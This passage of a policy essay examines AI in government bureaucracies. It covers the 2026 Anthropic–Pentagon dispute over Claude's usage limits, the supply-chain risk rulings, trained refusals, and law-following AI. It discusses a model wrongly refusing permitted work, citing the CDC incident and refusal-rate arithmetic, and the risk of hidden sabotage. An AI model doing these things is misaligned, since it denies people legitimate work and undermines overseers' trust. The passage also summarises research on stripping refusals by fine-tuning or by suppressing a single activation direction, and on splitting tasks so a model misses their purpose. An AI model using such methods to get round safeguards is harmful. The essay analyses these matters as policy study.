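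In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) called for clear lines of human responsibility and staff who can verify that a system works properly. They also argued that a civil service is stable partly because its members have different moral outlooks, so some will question an instruction that others accept. They warned that replacing many of these officials with one system removes that variety and could leave a bureaucracy much less able to resist extreme policies, even those of a legitimate government. On this view, an agency should keep more people than it needs to process its files, although the extra staff are hard to justify in a budget.

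An agency could make its existing reviewers a stronger check by combining their decisions. For example, a law could require the software to pause adverse decisions for two days and notify an outside body, such as a data protection authority, whenever at least five of the 20 reviewers each overrode more than a tenth of their cases in a week. A supervisor could then no longer cancel out those five reviewers' objections by passing their files to colleagues. But the pause would also help staff who opposed a lawful and humane policy. ICE officers rejected recommendations to release people so often that they could easily have triggered a pause against the more lenient program of 2013. Reviewers should therefore only be able to trigger the pause, and the outside body should decide within the two days whether the system may restart.

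## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026: refusals built into a purchased model

An agency can reassign a reviewer who blocks too many decisions, but it has no such power over the company that made its software. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, openly refused to let the Pentagon use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain and ordered its products out of military systems. One court ruled this illegal, and another upheld it under a different law. Anthropic stayed in business, but its refusal restrains the government only if the government cannot get what it wants elsewhere.

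### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

A vendor can write limits into its contract, as Anthropic did with its usage policy, a list of things that customers agree not to do with Claude. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon's version was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

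These limits depended on the Pentagon's honesty. Anthropic could not see what military users typed and had no technical way to enforce the policy. In the public version of Claude, separate software checks for harmful requests and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, that software only recorded a risk score for each request, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The Pentagon could therefore have broken the agreement without Anthropic knowing, whereas any refusal by Anthropic would have been visible.

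A developer can also train a model to refuse. The tendency is then part of the model, so it works even on a classified network that the developer cannot reach. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the behaviour it tries to train into Claude. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" or an employee might refuse to break competition law. The company shares Forethought's worry that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a seizure of power requires.

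The constitution allows Claude to decline a task and explain why, but it rules out deception and sabotage, so any refusal is supposed to be open. If a Claude agent replaced the caseworker who put her tenants' files at the bottom of the pile, it would have to tell her supervisor that it would not process them, and he could give them to someone else. Anthropic has a good reason for this restriction, since it admits that training is imperfect and may leave a model with harmful values or mistaken beliefs, and a model that hid its disobedience would be hard to correct. But the restriction means that trained refusals cannot replace the implementation slack that came from officials quietly not carrying out orders.

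The soldier passage may not apply to the Pentagon's version. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and notes there, without naming them, that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it.

### From the contract to the ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Both prohibitions were already in force, and the Pentagon had not identified them as a security risk.

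That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the former. The company also said AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon AI contract.

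The Pentagon also objected when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about its use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the question made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. The Pentagon treated the question as evidence of hostility, although asking was one of the few ways Anthropic could learn whether its customers were keeping to the contract.

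On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential supplies, to force the company to provide it without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

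At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Agencies carried out the president's post with very little slack. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing office, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. Veterans Affairs followed on 3 March. The agencies did this before anyone had given Anthropic notice or a chance to respond. They could act so fast because a few administrators controlled access for everyone. Removing a chatbot does little harm and is easy to reverse, but the same administrators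 could cut off a more important system just as quickly.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two laws with similar names for the danger and different definitions of it.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
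| Which court reviewed it | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

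Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin granted it a preliminary injunction in San Francisco, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 8 April, while the United States was fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

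In her final judgment of 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and stopped relying on Michael's warning. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust a company so hostile in the press. Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted this, because Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and officials were discussing how to use Mythos, the company's new model for finding software vulnerabilities.

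Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped clearance points. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he sent six identical letters without that explanation. The government conceded that no law allowed him to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and both sides agreed that it could choose its own supplier.

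### Why the appeals court sided with the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with the wording of FASCSA, which covers a risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its use to the government. The judges reasoned that people can manipulate things without bad motives, and that training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in this sense. They accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

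Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not matter to the majority. The Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber", so it would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic would shape each one through training. Hegseth could therefore make a clean break instead of reviewing every contractor's every use of Claude. The majority found no link between the designation and Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of that campaigning. The majority also held that the need for speed justified excluding Anthropic before hearing its objections.

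The Pentagon's best argument, which does not depend on sabotage, is that a commander has to know before an operation whether a tool will work. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon telephone them for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits, a kind of control he called an "operational veto". On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic would not allow battlefield management or weapons development, and asked "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?", using the administration's name for the Defense Department (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Those restrictions are broader than the two limits described in Lin's order. Thayer (2026) argued more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business,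 but that the Pentagon faces real uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her opinion, she interpreted "manipulate" from nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it meant deliberate subversion or deceit and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

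Her warning is hard to dismiss because the majority's reading covers many ordinary suppliers. The National Law Review pointed out that this reading could apply to any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked whether a logistics firm would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send unprotected employees into a war zone.

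The two courts disagree less about the law than their rulings suggest. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The courts do disagree about why Hegseth acted, and each is partly right. The failed negotiations explain why Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business, since the Pentagon had tolerated the company's opinions for years, but they do not explain an order forbidding a military caterer to use Claude for its accounts. Hegseth's post, in which he accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", is a better explanation for that order.

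### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Courts seldom grant such petitions, but Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

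In the meantime, the Pentagon can enforce the FASCSA designation. Its contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The National Law Review reported that Lin made her injunction permanent. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

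Anthropic could afford to refuse. It went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, about ten thousand times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. A company that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

### Finding another supplier

A policy that has to pass a series of clearances needs everyone's agreement, but when several companies sell the same thing, the government needs only one of them to agree. If four companies could do a job and each had an independent 50 percent chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6 percent of the time. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor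 that had just taken Anthropic's customer.

Companies also influence one another's decisions. After one refuses, others may feel freer to do the same, or they may see a chance to win its business. The designation strengthens the motive to compete for that business, because it penalizes the refusing company beyond the loss of the contract.

A government that doesn't want a supplier to be able to refuse it can use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Anyone who has downloaded the parameters can keep using the model even if its developer later objects, and can also retrain it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues largely disabled the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated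 by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found that each of the 13 open-weight models they studied had a single pattern of internal activity that produced refusals. With the pattern suppressed, the models mostly stopped refusing and otherwise worked almost as well as before. Developers may have made newer models more resistant to these methods, but a government that holds the parameters can keep trying to remove the refusals.

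Replacing a vendor takes longer than replacing an official. The Treasury took thirteen days to put Thomas Krause in charge of the staff David Lebryk had led, while the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. But the Pentagon kept using Claude during those months and could use another company's model for whatever Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's refusal would have caused a real delay only if no rival model had been good enough, and a lead like that is unlikely to last when there are several capable suppliers.

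### Whether a model would refuse

Trained refusals have one advantage over a company's refusal in that they apply each time someone uses the model, even when the vendor does not know how it is being used. If every agency used models that refused unlawful orders, a president who wanted a model to carry out such an order would have to find or build one that did not refuse, and people might notice.

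But a model often cannot detect the purpose of its work. Mass surveillance consists largely of matching names, addresses and travel records, which is also how an agency finds people who are owed a refund. An official who expects a refusal can divide the job into parts that look harmless or reword the request until the model complies. Division of labour gave many officials a chance to object, but here it could prevent a model from detecting what it was helping to do.

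The government can also find the refusals before it buys a model. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude on realistic tasks before anyone uses it in operations. A model that refused orders in these tests might never enter service. One that refused only in rare situations might pass, but it would partly justify Michael's fear that a tool could stop working when a commander needed it.

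A company's description of the behaviour it wants is not evidence of how its model behaves. A useful test would give a model pairs of orders that differed only in whether they were legal. One pair could ask an agent to terminate the records of 735 students, first after each student had received notice and lost an appeal, and then because of dismissed charges. The tester would have to count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful obedience, because unlawful orders are rare. A model might refuse 90 percent of unlawful orders and only 2 percent of lawful ones. If ten of 10,000 orders were unlawful, it would refuse nine of those and about 200 lawful ones. More than 95 percent of its refusals would be mistakes, and officials would soon demand a model without them.

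Such mistakes have already happened. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The government later cited the incident in court as evidence against Anthropic.

### Why a company should not have a veto

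Trump and Hegseth said that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. This is a serious objection, despite the insults that came with it. Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. A company that refuses autonomous weapons could later refuse to help enforce tax or environmental law, and a different owner could train a model to favour one party. People who welcome Anthropic's two limits may not want every AI company to have the same power over a government they had voted for.

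However, a company's refusal to sell something is not a veto if the government can buy it elsewhere. Similarly, Lebryk could refuse to carry out an order he thought illegal, though he had no right to keep his post. The objection becomes much stronger when an agency depends on one supplier or when the refusal appears only mid-task. Vendors are therefore in an awkward position, because their refusals are most acceptable when the government can easily get around them.

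Anthropic publicly announced its limits before the Pentagon relied on Claude for the uses in question. That gave the government time to look for another vendor and Congress a reason to debate the limits, neither of which a hidden refusal would have done. But the publicity was also what angered Hegseth, so a vendor that wanted to avoid the same treatment would have an incentive to keep its limits quiet.

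### A contract clause for civilian agencies

Both sides can exert control through procurement. A vendor can refuse to sell, and a government can change the terms for the whole industry at once, as Hegseth did in his January memo. In March 2026, GSA proposed a standard clause that would do much the same for civilian agencies. Vendors would have to license their AI systems for any lawful government purpose, and the systems could not refuse to produce an answer or analysis because of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA issued another draft in June.

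In any version of such a clause, a term about lawful use removes the usage policy. It would have ended Anthropic's two prohibitions without changing Claude's training. A term about refusals affects the model itself, because a developer would have to train out any refusal that rested only on its own values, or sell agencies a separate version. That would prevent problems like the one at the disease control agency, but it would also remove refusals that protect people from cruel policies that are lawful.

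The word "discretionary" allows a vendor to argue that a model that refuses to break the law is following the law and not the vendor's policy. But the vendor would have to prove this to the agency that gave the order, and after Anthropic's experience few vendors would want to try.

### Models that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, 2025) proposes building that distinction into the model. AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government would be loyal to the people they work for but would refuse to break a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. This largely answers the complaint about unelected companies, because legislators and courts would set the limits and every vendor could apply the same ones.

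The main objection is that somebody still has to decide what the law requires. The Justice Department's lawyers issue opinions that the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. If a model does not follow those opinions, the vendor's reading of the law overrides the government's. If it does, a president needs only one willing lawyer. Robodebt officials likewise obtained a legal opinion in favour of income averaging when they needed one.

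The objection is weaker in clear cases. A model could refuse to act against a court order that names the action, and it could stop and ask for a named official's signature when the law is doubtful. On 15 March 2025, an agent that followed this rule would have declined to process the flights to El Salvador after Judge Boasberg's order, although the pilots could have flown on without it. The rule would not help where the law itself is the problem. The registration of Dutch Jews in 1941 followed a published regulation, and a model trained to obey the occupiers' law would have carried it out. The rule also might not preserve Anthropic's limit on surveillance, since the company's complaint was that existing law had not caught up with AI.

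### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe has also proposed requiring the executive branch to get approval from Congress before it deploys AI agents. This would create a clearance point that the president could not fill with his own appointee. Congress could ask what an agent would do, which human steps it would replace and who could stop it before the agency dismissed the people who did the work. Congress could also write limits like Anthropic's into law, so that they no longer depended on one company's willingness to lose a contract.

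The main objection is that Congress is too slow and too partisan for the job. It could not hold a serious vote on even a tenth of the AI uses that civilian agencies already list each year. It would have to approve broad categories, and agencies would then describe new systems to fit them. A president whose party controlled both houses might get approval for almost anything, while one who faced a hostile Congress might be unable to deploy even an AI agent that only paid benefits faster.

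A narrower rule would avoid much of this. Congress could require approval only for agents that take something away from people, or use force against them, without a human decision in each case. The approval could expire after two years, or earlier if the agency widened the agent's powers by changing its instructions. An agency could still mislead Congress about what the agent did, as Australian officials misled their Cabinet, so the law would also have to give a congressional auditor access to the agent's instructions and logs.
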